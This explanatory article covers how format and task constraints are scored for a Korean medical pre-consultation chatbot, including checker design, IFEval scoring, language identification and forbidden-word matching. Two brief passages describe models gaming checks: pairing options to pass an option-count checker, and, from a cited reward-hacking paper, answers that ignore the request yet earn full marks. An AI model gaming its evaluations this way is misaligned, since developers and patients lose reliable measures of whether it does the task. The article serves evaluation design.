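# Format and Task Constraints in Evaluating Language Model Outputs: From Response Format to Clinical Utility

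## What format constraints and task constraints are

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to instructions. A company that builds a product on one usually gives it both format constraints and task constraints. A *format constraint* is a requirement on the form of the output that a program can test, such as "write only in Korean", a length limit, or a layout that other software can read. A *task constraint* is a requirement that the output do its job, and it takes judgement to tell whether it does. A reply can meet one kind of constraint and fail the other, so an evaluation of how well the product works has to score both.

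Medical pre-consultation, which means questioning a patient about symptoms and history before they see a doctor, illustrates the difference. *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as collecting as much relevant information as possible, from symptoms to family history. Several of the same researchers, from the Korean company AITRICS and the university KAIST, had earlier built a pre-consultation chatbot and sorted its duties into format constraints and task constraints. *Format Inertia* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the chatbot, which the researchers have also run in VDoc, a pre-consultation service in South Korea.

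### The chatbot and its six rules

The chatbot asks the patient a question and gives a short list of possible answers to choose from. Lim and colleagues score each *turn*, which is one question with its answer options. Before the first turn, the model receives a brief summary of the case. One of their examples describes a 45-year-old man with a persistent cough and unintended weight loss, whose symptoms began within the last three months and are in the right side of the chest and around the breastbone.

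The instructions cast the model as a physician who must write the best next question for telling the possible diseases apart, given the summary and the consultation so far. Six numbered rules follow. In paraphrase:

1. Use only Korean.
2. Ask only questions that collect medically useful information needed for the diagnosis.
3. Give two to five options.
4. Don't offer "Other" as an option.
5. Write the output in YAML.
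6. End the question with 요? (*yo?*), a polite ending in Korean.

YAML is a plain-text data format that people and programs can both read. In *YAML Ain't Markup Language (YAML™) version 1.2* (YAML Language Development Team, 2021), a colon separates a label from its value, and a dash marks each item in a list. An app can therefore split a YAML reply into a question and a set of options to display, which is much harder with an ordinary paragraph.

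Lim and colleagues turn each rule into a named constraint. Five of the six are format constraints, which they check with a modified version of IFEval, a benchmark from Zhou, Lu and colleagues' *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). The sixth, clinical utility, is a task constraint.

| Constraint | What it requires of this chatbot | A reply that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
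| `response_format` | A question and its options in YAML | The same content run together as ordinary sentences |
| `response_language` | Korean and no other language | A question in French |
| `forbidden_words` | No option reading "Other" | A list of painkillers that includes "Other" |
| `number_options` | Two to five options | Eight places where the pain might be |
| `sentence_startend` | A question ending in 요? | A fragment: "Time of day when the pain is worst?" |
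| `clinical_utility` | A question that draws out new information relevant to the diagnosis | A question about when the symptoms began, after the patient has already answered it |

Take the man with the cough. A turn that meets all six constraints could look like this:

```yaml
question: "밤에 옷이 젖을 만큼 땀을 흘리시나요?"
options:
  - "거의 매일 밤"
  - "일주일에 한두 번"
  - "전혀 없음"
```

In English, the question is "Do you sweat enough at night to soak your clothes?" and the options are "Almost every night", "Once or twice a week" and "Never". The YAML is valid, there are three options, none of them is "Other", the text is Korean apart from the two labels, and the question ends in 요?. It also covers something the summary leaves open. The answer matters because the patient, played in the evaluation by a second language model with a much fuller profile, has pulmonary tuberculosis, with night sweats among the symptoms.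 "Never" would also have been a useful answer from another patient. Seo and colleagues count the options a patient leaves unselected as information too, because the absence of a symptom can matter as much as its presence in telling diseases apart.

Now suppose the consultation has reached its tenth turn, and back in the fourth the patient said that the cough began two months ago. The chatbot produces this:

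```yaml
question: "기침은 언제부터 시작되었나요?"
options:
  - "한 달이 안 됨"
  - "한 달에서 석 달 사이"
  - "석 달이 넘음"
```

The question "When did the cough start?", with the options "less than a month ago", "between one and three months ago", and "more than three months ago", also meets all five format constraints. But the patient has already given this information, and the options only let him repeat it in less detail. Lim and colleagues illustrate this failure with a similar pair of questions. The chatbot asks when the patient started feeling sick in turn 4 and when the symptoms started in turn 10.

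### Checkers, judges and their mistakes

A *checker* is a deterministic program that returns pass or fail for one format constraint, so the same text always gets the same verdict. For example, the checker for the number of options reads the YAML, counts the items in the list and passes the output if there are two to five. A *judge* is a language model prompted to decide whether an output meets a criterion. Lim and colleagues use a judge for clinical utility. They prompt it with the conversation so far, the new question and the options, and it must return true or false.

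The cough question shows why a checker can't replace the judge. It may well be sensible to ask in the first turn of a consultation, but it is useless in the tenth, after the patient has answered it. The text is the same in both turns, so a program whose only input is the turn must give both the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

If the program had the whole conversation, it could reject exact repeats. But "when did you start feeling sick" and "when did the symptoms start" are different strings, so the program would have to recognise that both ask for the same fact. For a new question, it would also have to work out whether the answer bears on any disease this patient might have, which takes medical judgement that no short rule covers.

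One could prompt a judge to count options, but the main reason to use a program instead is that it needs almost no computation. Anyone can also read the rule it applies. *VerIF* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, recommends using code to check requirements such as length and keywords, and a language model to check style and content. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) divides the checks the same way.

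Both tools make mistakes. A *false pass* is a pass verdict on an output that breaks the constraint, and a *false fail* is a fail verdict on one that meets it. For example, the usual Korean word for "other" on a form, 기타 (*gita*), is also the word for guitar. A checker that fails any turn in which those two characters appear anywhere among the options would produce a false fail if the chatbot listed "playing the guitar" as a possible cause of a patient's sore wrist and no option read "Other". The same checker would pass an option reading 그 외 ("besides these"), which is "Other" under a different name. Whether this is a false pass depends on whether the rule forbids one particular word or any catch-all answer, and the instruction to the chatbot doesn't specify which.

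A judge, by contrast, gives a false pass if it accepts the repeated cough question as new, and a false fail if it rejects a follow-up that resembles an earlier question but asks for something the patient hasn't yet said, such as whether the cough has changed since it began.

### From verdicts to rates

Lim and colleagues summarise the verdicts in two numbers. The *format satisfaction rate*, which they abbreviate to FCSR, is the share of turns that meet every format constraint. The *task satisfaction rate*, TCSR, is the share that meet every task constraint:

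$$\text{FCSR} = \frac{\text{turns that meet all format constraints}}{\text{all turns}} \qquad \text{TCSR} = \frac{\text{turns that meet all task constraints}}{\text{all turns}}$$

To see what "all" does to the first rate, write $c_k(t) = 1$ if turn $t$ passes checker $k$ and $0$ if it fails, and let $j(t)$ be the judge's verdict in the same notation. Over $N$ turns,

$$\text{FCSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_1(t)\,c_2(t)\,c_3(t)\,c_4(t)\,c_5(t), \qquad \text{TCSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} j(t).$$

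The product equals 1 only when all five factors do, so a turn whose only fault is having six options lowers the FCSR as much as a turn in French prose. The FCSR also can't be calculated from the pass rates for the individual rules alone. If the chatbot meets each of the five rules on 96 turns out of 100, the FCSR could be anywhere from 0.80, when no two failures fall on the same turn and twenty turns fail, to 0.96, when all the failures fall on the same four turns. The TCSR doesn't have this problem here because there is only one task constraint.

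Both formulas pool the turns of all consultations, so a consultation of twelve turns weighs three times as much as one of four.

What the formulas count in practice is verdicts, and the verdicts contain errors. For either rate,

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{true rate} + \frac{\text{false passes} - \text{false fails}}{N},$$

where the errors are errors about whole turns. Three false passes and three false fails in a hundred turns leave the rate exactly right, with six turns scored wrongly. For the FCSR the two kinds of error also arise differently. One mistaken checker is enough to fail a turn that deserves to pass. A turn that deserves to fail gets through only if every checker passes it, including each one whose rule the turn breaks.

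### Where the border blurs

Much of the research on instruction following uses the terms *hard* and *soft* constraints instead. *IFDECORATOR* (2025), another paper on training models to follow instructions, defines a hard constraint as an explicit requirement with a clear yes-or-no answer that a script can check, and a soft constraint as an open-ended requirement that needs human judgement. "Exactly 100 words" is hard, and a request for a certain emotional tone is soft. The paper puts these definitions in a prompt for a language model that sorts the constraints, so the sorting itself also takes judgement.

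The distinction between hard and soft constraints classifies requirements by how one tests them, while the distinction between format and task constraints classifies them mainly by what they are about. Both distinctions separate the same five of the chatbot's rules from the sixth, partly because of which rules its makers chose. A rule that questions should sound warm would be about form, but no program could settle whether a question met it. When the task is to add up a column of figures, getting the total right is the whole task, and a program can easily check it.

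*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) draws another distinction, between the *request*, which is the task the user wants done, and the *constraints*, which are the conditions the answer has to satisfy. IFEval-type benchmarks use programs to check only the constraints, so an answer that ignores the request can still get full marks. In the chatbot's instructions, the request also appears as the second numbered rule and is scored separately.

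A politeness requirement can be partly a format constraint and partly a task constraint. The checker for `sentence_startend` has to look only at the last two characters of the question. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park et al., 2026), a framework for testing Korean voice assistants in cars, distinguishes an informal polite style, with endings such as *-haeyo* or *-ayo*, from a formal polite style, with endings such as *-da* and *-kka*. A doctor who asks 언제부터 아프셨습니까? ("since when have you been ill?") is using the more formal style, but the question fails because it ends in 까?. The question 그것도 기억 못 하세요? ("can't you even remember that?") is an insult, but it passes because it ends in 요?.

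Neither verdict is an error if the constraint is "ends in 요?". Both are errors if the constraint is "polite". Lim and colleagues leave some room here themselves: their general definition asks that every sentence begin and end in the appropriate grammatical form, while the rule they give the chatbot covers only the end of the question. Jeong and colleagues use both tools. They test each sentence's ending against the required style, and one mismatch fails the reply at once. Replies that get through go on to three model judges, which assess the style in context. (A language model also does the splitting into sentences, so the suffix test isn't purely mechanical either.)

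A constraint is verifiable only relative to a precise definition, even when it looks far simpler than politeness. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) write their test for an exact word count as a formula, which requires them to define "word". They define it as any stretch of characters between spaces, and they count all visible text in the reply, including headings. They note that splitting the text differently could change how many replies pass. By their definition, 약을 드셨나요? ("did you take the medicine?") has two words, but Korean school grammar counts three because it treats the object marker 을 as a separate word.

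"Only Korean" has the same problem. The chatbot's instructions require the English labels "Question" and "Options", so a checker that applied the language rule literally would fail every reply in the correct format. The checker has to exempt the labels, and someone has to decide whether to allow "MRI", which Korean doctors also write in Latin letters. The labels are also capitalised in the instructions but not in the published examples, so a program that looks up "question" may not find "Question".

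Replies can also meet some requirements partially. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) is a benchmark that uses programs to check formatting, vocabulary and syntax, and a judge to check meaning and business or legal rules. The programs give each reply a compliance score between 0 and 1, and the benchmark counts 0.5 or higher as a pass. Its designers chose that threshold, and a stricter one would fail replies that now pass.

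## How programs check structure, option counts, language and forbidden words

The chatbot's format checks derive from IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in November 2023. Evaluators still use its scoring scheme, and IFEval already had many of the difficulties of checking text by program.

### IFEval's strict and loose scores

IFEval covers 25 types of instruction that a program can check. They include word limits, a ban on commas, a closing phrase, a number of bullet points, a response language, forbidden words and output in JSON, a data format similar to YAML. The benchmark has 541 prompts, each combining an ordinary request with one or more of these instructions. Each of the chatbot's five rules resembles a type in the list, but three of the 25 types don't apply to Korean because they concern capital letters, which Korean doesn't have.

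Attaching instructions to requests at random can produce absurd prompts, such as one that asks for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. Zhou and colleagues therefore added one to three instructions to each request, had a language model remove the illogical combinations and reword the rest, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

The *strict* score comes from running the program for each instruction on the reply exactly as the model wrote it. This produces some false fails. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", a model may bold the sentence, which in Markdown (a simple notation for formatting text) means adding asterisks around it. The asterisks break the match, though a reader would say that the model followed the instruction.

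The *loose* score is meant to fix this. It uses three edits: delete the Markdown formatting marks, delete the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), and delete the last line (often "Hope it helps."). Each edit can be on or off, which gives $2^3 = 8$ versions of the reply, including the unchanged one. The reply passes if any version does. If $S(r, i)$ is 1 when reply $r$ passes the program for instruction $i$ and 0 when it fails, and $T$ is the set of eight transformations, then

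$$L(r, i) = \max_{t \in T} S(t(r), i).$$

Since $T$ includes leaving the reply unchanged, $L$ is never lower than $S$. Loose scoring can pass a reply that strict scoring failed unfairly, but it keeps every false pass and adds new ones. Zhou and colleagues give word limits as an example. A 120-word reply breaks a 100-word limit, but it passes under loose scoring if removing its first line cuts at least 20 words. They therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

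These edits suit emails and essays, where the outer lines are often pleasantries. They would do real damage to the chatbot's scores, because the last line of its YAML is an answer option. Take this turn, which asks which painkiller the patient took and offers ibuprofen, acetaminophen, aspirin, naproxen, "none taken" and "Other":

```yaml
question: "어떤 진통제를 드셨나요?"
options:
  - "이부프로펜"
  - "아세트아미노펜"
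  - "아스피린"
  - "나프록센"
  - "복용하지 않음"
  - "기타"
```

The turn has six options, one more than allowed, and the sixth is the forbidden "Other". Removing the last line fixes both problems, so the turn passes all five checks under loose scoring. Because "Other" usually comes last in a list, loose scoring would miss this violation where it most often occurs.

The loose score can also produce false passes because the scoring code from Google Research (2024) tests each instruction separately against all eight versions, so two instructions can pass on different versions. Suppose a prompt asks for a title in double angle brackets and no commas anywhere, and the reply's only comma is in its opening title, "<<Rest, water and sleep>>". The title test passes on the original reply, and the comma test passes on a version without the first line. The loose score then counts the prompt as fully followed, even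 though no single version obeys both instructions.

The same code fails any blank version. Otherwise, every one-line reply would satisfy every ban, because deleting its only line leaves an empty text with no commas or forbidden words.

IFEval reports both its strict and loose scores in two forms, the share of prompts on which every instruction passes and the share of individual instructions that pass. The FCSR takes the first form. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a UK government implementation, averages all four numbers into a final accuracy. If a reply to a one-instruction prompt passes only the loose check, it therefore earns half marks, and readers can't tell from the final accuracy how much of it came from half marks.

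Lim and colleagues describe their validator as "strictly coded" but don't give its rules for cleaning up or matching text. The pseudocode in the rest of this section shows common ways to write such checks, which may differ from theirs.

### Structure and the number of options

To check the structure, a program has to find the YAML in the reply, parse it (turn the text into labelled data) and confirm that the right fields are there. It can count the options only after these steps.

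```text
text = extract(reply)            # decide what to ignore
data = parse_yaml(text)          # a syntax error is a fail
require: the labels are exactly "question" and "options"
require: question is a non-empty text
require: options is a list of non-empty texts
response_format = pass

n = length(options)
number_options = pass if 2 <= n <= 5, otherwise fail
```

Most of the trouble is in the first line. Language models often wrap structured output in a *code fence*, which is a line of three backticks above the text and another below it. Chat apps display whatever is between them in a box. But YAML reserves the backtick, so a parser that receives the whole reply stops with an error at the first character. If `extract` removes the fence, the same reply passes. (IFEval's loose scoring would also rescue it, since deleting the first and last lines removes exactly the fence.)

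The right verdict depends on what the app does with the reply. If the app strips code fences before it looks for the question, the patient sees a normal question, so the checker should pass the reply. If the app doesn't strip them, the patient sees an error message or nothing, so the checker should fail it. The simplest way to keep the checker consistent with the app is to have both call the same extraction code.

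An introductory sentence before the YAML can cause a parsing error, depending on its punctuation. Suppose the reply opens with 다음 질문입니다. ("Here is the next question.") and the correct YAML follows on the next line. The parser reads the sentence as the start of a value and reports an error when it reaches the colon after `question`. If the sentence ends in a colon instead, the parser reads it as a third label with no value, and reads the question and options as usual. That reply fails a checker that requires exactly two labels but passes one that only looks for the two it needs.

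A more lenient `extract` could take the first fenced block in the reply and ignore everything else. That would handle any introduction, but it would also pass a reply with two fenced blocks, such as a draft question and an improved one. The program would check only the draft, although the patient might see both.

Parsers can also change the content. PyYAML, a widely used Python library, follows an older version of YAML in which an unquoted 22:00 is a number in base 60. If the chatbot asks when the pain usually starts and offers an unquoted 22:00 as an option, the app receives the number 1320. Counting the options would miss this error, but the requirement that every option be text catches it.

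The result of an option count depends on what the program counts as an option. If it counts list items, two options that both read 예 ("yes") pass as a list of two, even though the patient has no choice. If it counts distinct texts, it finds only one option and the turn fails. Counting distinct texts still doesn't catch 아침 and 오전, which both mean "morning", because the strings differ.

The number of options is also a poor measure of how much the patient has to read. Lim and colleagues' turn listing eight places for the pain fails the check, but it would pass if the places were joined in pairs, such as "forehead or temples", to make four options. The patient would still have to read all eight places, and the doctor couldn't tell which place in the chosen pair the patient meant. A model rewarded for passing the checker could learn to do this.

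IFEval counts list items without parsing the text. In the tests that Google Research (2024) published for its checkers, a line that starts with an asterisk or a dash counts as an item, even without a space after the mark. An asterisk in the middle of a sentence or a row of three asterisks between paragraphs doesn't count. Each option in the chatbot's YAML starts with a dash, so this method would count the options correctly if the reply contained no other lists. It would count too many if the chatbot listed the patient's symptoms with dashes before asking its question. Parsing the YAML avoids this error by counting only the items under `options`.

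When parsing fails, the other checks have no question or options to examine. How the evaluator treats these missing checks doesn't affect the FCSR, because the turn has already failed, but it does affect the pass rates for individual rules. If 10 turns out of 100 fail to parse and the other 90 all have an acceptable number of options, the pass rate for `number_options` is 90% if the evaluator counts the missing checks as fails and 100% if the evaluator leaves them out.

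### Forcing the structure while the model writes

A developer can also prevent most structural errors instead of detecting them. A language model writes a reply one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. In *schema-constrained decoding*, the developer supplies a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the permitted structure, usually for JSON. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to an output that fits the schema and rules out the rest. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$, and $a(v)$ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the model draws the next token from

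$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)\,a(v)}{\sum_u p(u)\,a(u)}.$$

A reply that isn't cut off therefore has both required labels, one followed by text and the other by a list. The list will have two to five items if the schema sets that limit and the software enforces it.

The guarantee has gaps even for structure. A reply that reaches the length limit is cut off and isn't valid. Implementations also differ in which parts of a schema they enforce, so a developer can set a maximum of five options and still get six. The schema doesn't control what the text says, so the question can be in French, two options can be the same, and the turn can repeat a question the patient has already answered.

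The filter can also make a reply worse. If the model would have written six options, the filter ends the list after five, even if the sixth was the important one. A schema with only a question and a list of options also forces every reply into that form. If a patient describes crushing chest pain, the best output may be an instruction to call an ambulance, but the decoder will produce a multiple-choice question unless the developer has added a field for warnings.

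When this method is used, a pass on `response_format` is mostly due to the decoder, so it is weak evidence of how well the model follows instructions. A high FCSR then depends on whether the system's outputs meet the remaining rules.

### Which language the reply is in

A *language identifier* is a program that guesses the language of a text, typically from statistics about the words and letter sequences in each language. An evaluator can run it on the whole reply, on each line or on each word, and the choice affects which mistakes the program finds.

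The simplest way to check a reply's language is to run a language identifier on the whole reply. NeuralTrust, a software vendor, documents a check of this kind, which scores a reply 1 if the identifier returns the expected language and 0 if it doesn't. The result depends on the bulk of the text, so a few foreign words don't change it. Google Research has tests that require this tolerance, in which "Desayunamos en McDonald's hoy" has to count as Spanish and "Today we visit the Louvre" as English. But a Korean question with four options in Korean and a fifth in French will probably pass too, because most of the text is Korean.

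Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, study models that answer in the wrong language, either entirely or for a line or a word here and there. They check language by line and by word. To check lines, they split each response at the line breaks and run a language identifier called fastText on each piece. They found no identifier good enough for single words, so they use a rule of thumb. In languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, such as Korean, the program looks for words from an English word list, because the intruding words are mostly English. In languages that do use it, the program looks for characters from other scripts.

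From these checks they calculate two rates. The *line-level pass rate* (LPR) is the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. The *word-level pass rate* (WPR) is the share with no stray words, among the responses that passed the line test. With $R$ for the set of all responses, $E_L$ for those with a line error, $E_W$ for those with a word error, and the backslash for "without",

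$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}.$$

Suppose that 10 turns out of 100 contain a line in the wrong language, and that 9 of the other 90 contain a stray English word. The LPR is 90/100 = 0.90 and the WPR is 81/90 = 0.90. When the two are multiplied, the 90s cancel, leaving 81/100, the share of turns with neither kind of language error. This share would go into an FCSR.

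Marchisio and colleagues combine the rates differently, using the harmonic mean $2 \times \text{LPR} \times \text{WPR} / (\text{LPR} + \text{WPR})$, which here is 0.90. They chose it because it stays low if either rate is very low. In their example, a model answers Arabic prompts in English 99 times out of 100. The one Arabic response has no stray words, so the WPR is 100%, but the harmonic mean is 2%. For a chatbot that gets the language right most of the time, though, the harmonic mean overstates the share of clean turns.

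An evaluator could also count correct lines across all responses, which gives a model partial credit when it gets most of a response right. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) reports both figures for an older model, Llama3-8B. In Hindi, 8.0% of its responses passed, but 15.1% of its lines were in the right language.

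#### Short texts

Marchisio and colleagues apply the language identifier fastText only to sequences of more than four words, because it is less precise on shorter ones. They also removed benchmark prompts that would produce unsuitable responses: single words or phrases, multiple-choice questions, lists, and data formats such as HTML. The chatbot's output has nearly all of these features, because it is a multiple-choice question with a list of short phrases in a data format.

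Korean makes this worse because it attaches grammatical particles to nouns and so uses fewer spaces than English. The question 증상이 언제 시작되었나요? ("When did the symptoms start?") has only three words when split on spaces, so a line test with a minimum of five words would skip it. The test would skip the options too, so a turn could pass without the language identifier checking any of it.

If this question had two options from Lim and colleagues' French example, "Aujourd'hui" and "Hier" ("today" and "yesterday"), all three lines would be too short for the line test. The word test would also miss the French options because it searches Korean text only for English. The turn would therefore pass both tests, even though the patient may not be able to read any of the answers.

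Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, point out this limitation of the word-level pass rate and try to identify the language of every word instead. They use Lingua, which they describe as the most accurate identifier for single words, and fastText for languages Lingua doesn't cover. They split Korean text with a Korean tokenizer first. They then calculate an entropy, which rises as unexpected languages take up more of the output, instead of a pass or fail. At line level, this measure correlates closely with the pass rate, at −0.83 (negative because one measures errors and the other successes). The correlation is only −0.50 at word level, so the choice of method matters more for word-level checks.

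Even a very good language identifier can't tell which language some single words are in. "Hier" means "yesterday" in French and "here" in German, and "pain" is a symptom in English and bread in French.

For Korean there is a much simpler test. Almost no other language uses Hangul, the Korean alphabet, so a program can look at the script and skip the statistics:

```text
for each text in [question] + options:
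    remove any name or abbreviation on the allowed list
    if a letter from outside Hangul remains: fail
pass
```

This check works on a text of one syllable. It rejects both French options, and it ignores the labels because it runs on the parsed fields. It can't detect a foreign language written in Korean letters. For example, 페인이 언제 스타트했나요? also asks when the pain started, but it spells the English words "pain" and "start" in Hangul. Koreans borrow many English words this way, so no test based on the script can distinguish an accepted loanword from a model's lapse into English.

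#### Drug names in Latin letters

The allowed list in the pseudocode is for abbreviations such as "MRI" and for drug names that a patient may know in English from the box. Marchisio and colleagues try not to penalise such natural mixing. They look only for English words that don't typically occur in the other language, and leave capitalised entries out of their word list because these are often names or acronyms.

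Such a list can separate drug names that a hospital would have no reason to treat differently. "Tylenol" is a capitalized brand name, so it isn't on the list and passes. The word "aspirin" is an ordinary lower-case noun in English dictionaries, so it is likely to be on the list and fail. Korean particles can also make a program miss an English word. A Korean sentence about taking aspirin may contain aspirin을, with the object marker attached, and a program that splits text at spaces will look up the whole string, not find it in the list, and pass it.

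*RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a method for producing training data with many constraints per prompt, takes the opposite approach. A reply that must be in a given language fails if it contains words from another language, unless the instruction asks for more than one. The paper lists language among the constraints that a program checks, but the rule appears in the prompt for a language model judge, which has to decide what counts as a word from another language.

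The methods give different results for every one of these turns except the last. The table assumes that each test runs on the question and the options without their YAML labels, and that the allowed list is empty.

| Turn | Lines over four words | English word list | Hangul only | No mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Korean question, options "Aujourd'hui" and "Hier" | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
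| Korean question, one option "Tylenol" | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Korean question, one option "aspirin" | Pass | Fail, if the list has the word | Fail | Fail |
| 페인이 언제 스타트했나요? with Korean options | Pass | Pass | Pass | Depends on the judge |

For a medical service, the Hangul test with an allowed list seems better than the no-mixing rule. The no-mixing rule is easy to state and matches the literal instruction to use only Korean, but it would push the chatbot towards spelling every drug name in Hangul, even for a patient holding a box labelled "Tylenol". Someone has to maintain the allowed list, and two evaluations are comparable only if they used the same one.

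### Forbidden words

An evaluator has to decide where to look for a forbidden word before deciding how to match it. Lim and colleagues give two different answers. They instruct the chatbot not to include "Other" as an option, but their table of constraints requires prohibited terms to be "entirely excluded from the response", which covers the question too. A turn that asks "Any other symptoms?" and offers fever, cough and fatigue therefore follows the instruction but fails a validator based on the table.

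In Korean, the result depends on the wording. Both "기타 증상이 있으신가요?" and "다른 증상이 있으신가요?" ask whether the patient has other symptoms, but only the first creates the conflict, because it contains 기타, the word for "Other" on forms. A chatbot that tends to use 다른 would get a better score for the same question.

The instruction probably reflects the rule's purpose better than the table does. An option that reads "Other" gives the doctor almost no information, whereas a question about other symptoms can be useful. Checking only the options also avoids many accidental matches. The table's version would make more sense for a word that patients should never see, such as the name of a withdrawn drug.

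#### Four ways to match a word

*Substring matching* looks for a forbidden word anywhere in the text, including inside longer words. Code from the software company DataRobot does this after converting both the forbidden word and the text to lower case. If the chatbot worked in English and the check covered the whole turn, "Has your mother or brother had tuberculosis?" would fail, because "mother" and "brother" both contain the forbidden word "other".

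*Whole-word matching* counts a forbidden word only when it appears as a separate word. One Google Research test bans "gene" and "transform" in a paragraph about the "Generative Pre-trained Transformer". The paragraph must pass because neither word appears on its own, although a substring check would find both. Neither method is case-sensitive.

A third approach reduces words to a basic form before checking them. This can be a *stem*, which is what remains after a program cuts off common endings, or a *lemma*, the form under which a dictionary lists the word. Suppose "transform" is banned. A common stemming program cuts "transformer" down to "transform", so a stem check rejects it, but a lemma check allows it because "transformer" has its own dictionary entry. Stems are safer if the aim is to stop a model from using a word in any form, but they also catch more words that nobody meant to ban.

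Finally, a program can compare meanings. It might convert each option into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how close that list is to the one for "Other", or it might use a language model to make the comparison. This is the only approach that might catch paraphrases nobody listed in advance. It also requires a threshold or a judgement, so the forbidden-words rule is no longer a format constraint in the usual sense.

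Checking for forbidden words by meaning can also produce errors. In Lim and colleagues' example of a turn that satisfies the ban on "Other", the options for a painkiller are ibuprofen, acetaminophen, aspirin and "None". A meaning check could easily reject "None" because it is close to "none of these", a catch-all much like "Other". The list also gives a patient who took naproxen no true answer. Banning "Other" makes the answers more specific only if the list covers what patients actually take.

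#### Particles and homonyms

Simple matching works less well in Korean than in English. Whole-word matching relies on spaces, but Korean attaches particles directly to nouns. 기타 ("other") becomes 기타를, 기타는 or 기타가 depending on its role in the sentence, and a search for the whole word 기타 misses all three. A program that accepts any text starting with 기타 finds them, but it also matches 기타 when it means "guitar".

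A *morphological analyser* is a program that splits Korean words into their parts. It separates 기타를 into 기타 and the object marker 를, which solves the problem with particles. It can't separate the two meanings of 기타, "other" and "guitar", because both are nouns with the same dictionary form and differ only in context. Missing spaces can also cause accidental matches. "Taking a plane" is 비행기 타고 in standard spelling, but people often leave out the space in informal writing, and 비행기타고 contains 기타 across the boundary between the two words.

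The table shows the results of applying four methods to individual options. The marked verdicts are wrong if we read the rule as a ban on any catch-all answer.

| Option | Substring | Word between spaces | After splitting into parts | Whole option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 기타 ("Other") | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 기타(직접 입력) ("Other (type it in)") | Fail | Pass (wrong) | Fail | Pass (wrong) |
| 기타를 칠 때 ("when playing the guitar") | Fail (wrong) | Pass | Fail (wrong) | Pass |
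| 비행기타고 난 뒤 ("after taking a plane") | Fail (wrong) | Pass | Pass, if the split is correct | Pass |
| 그 외 ("besides these") | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) |

The last column compares the entire option with a list of banned ones:

```text
banned = {"기타"}
for each option in options:
    if normalise(option) is in banned: fail
pass
```

Whole-option matching never counts the guitar as "Other", and both of its errors can be fixed by adding the missing phrase to the list. Catch-all answers are short and there aren't many usual ways to write one in Korean, so a list of a dozen phrases would probably cover most of them. That makes whole-option matching the best of the simple methods for this rule, though it would be a poor choice for a word that can appear in the middle of a sentence.

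The `normalise` step removes spaces and punctuation at the ends. It also has to convert both texts to the same form, because computers can store a Korean syllable in two ways. The syllable 기 can be one character, or two characters, its consonant and vowel, displayed as one syllable. The two versions look identical but don't match, so without the conversion, an option that reads as "Other" will pass the check.

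### The ending of the question

The check for `sentence_startend` has to trim and test the parsed question, because the full reply ends with an answer option. IFEval's check for closing phrases looks at the end of the entire reply, so it would fail every correct turn. The program also has to convert full-width question marks (？) to ordinary ones, because they are separate characters and would cause false fails. If the chatbot adds the syllable 요 to Lim and colleagues' fragment about the time of day when the pain is worst, changing 시간대? to 시간대요?, the question passes even though it is still a fragment.

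## How often the programs are wrong, and what benchmark scores leave out

A person can measure how often a checker is wrong by judging the same outputs without seeing the program's verdicts. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026) reports such an audit. CAPITU is a benchmark for Brazilian Portuguese with 59 types of instruction, each checked by a program. Models write short texts about Brazilian novels under rules such as a word limit, a ban on first-person pronouns or a maximum number of words ending in *-mente*, the Portuguese "-ly".

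### Auditing the checkers

The audit covers 100 verdicts, 47 fails and 53 passes, on outputs from six models. One annotator judged whether each output followed the instruction and agreed with the program 92 times. All eight disagreements were false fails, in which the program failed an output that had followed the instruction.

Five of the eight concerned bullet lists. The prompt didn't say how long the list should be, but the program required a minimum number of items, which the benchmark's software had picked at random. Two more came from the word *nos*, which can mean "us" but also "in the", as in *nos momentos* ("in the moments"). The program's rule for telling the two meanings apart failed. In the last case, the program was counting connectives such as "therefore", but its word list left out some valid forms.

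So most of the errors arose because the program tested a requirement that the model had never received, not because Portuguese was difficult to read. Lim and colleagues' ban on "Other" has a similar weakness, because their instruction and their table state it differently. A developer can find such mismatches by comparing each instruction with its code before anyone labels an output.

The 92% agreement rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because Bonás and colleagues deliberately sampled almost as many fails as passes, while most verdicts in the benchmark are passes. Eight of the 47 fails (17%) were wrong, though with a sample this small the true share could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Suppose a model passes 90% of its checks. If 17% of the other 10% are false fails, they make up 1.7% of all verdicts, and the model's true pass rate is 91.7%. Bonás and colleagues reach a similar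 correction of one to two percentage points for most models.

They also conclude that their scores are lower bounds, because the audit found no false passes. A sample of 53 passes is too small to establish this, though it may be true. If 5.5% of all passes were wrong, a random sample of 53 would still contain no wrong ones about one time in twenty, because $(1 - 0.055)^{53} \approx 0.05$. False passes would then add about 5 points to the score of the model with a 90% pass rate, more than the false fails take away. The audit also had only 53 passes for 59 instruction types, so the annotator saw no passes for at least six types.

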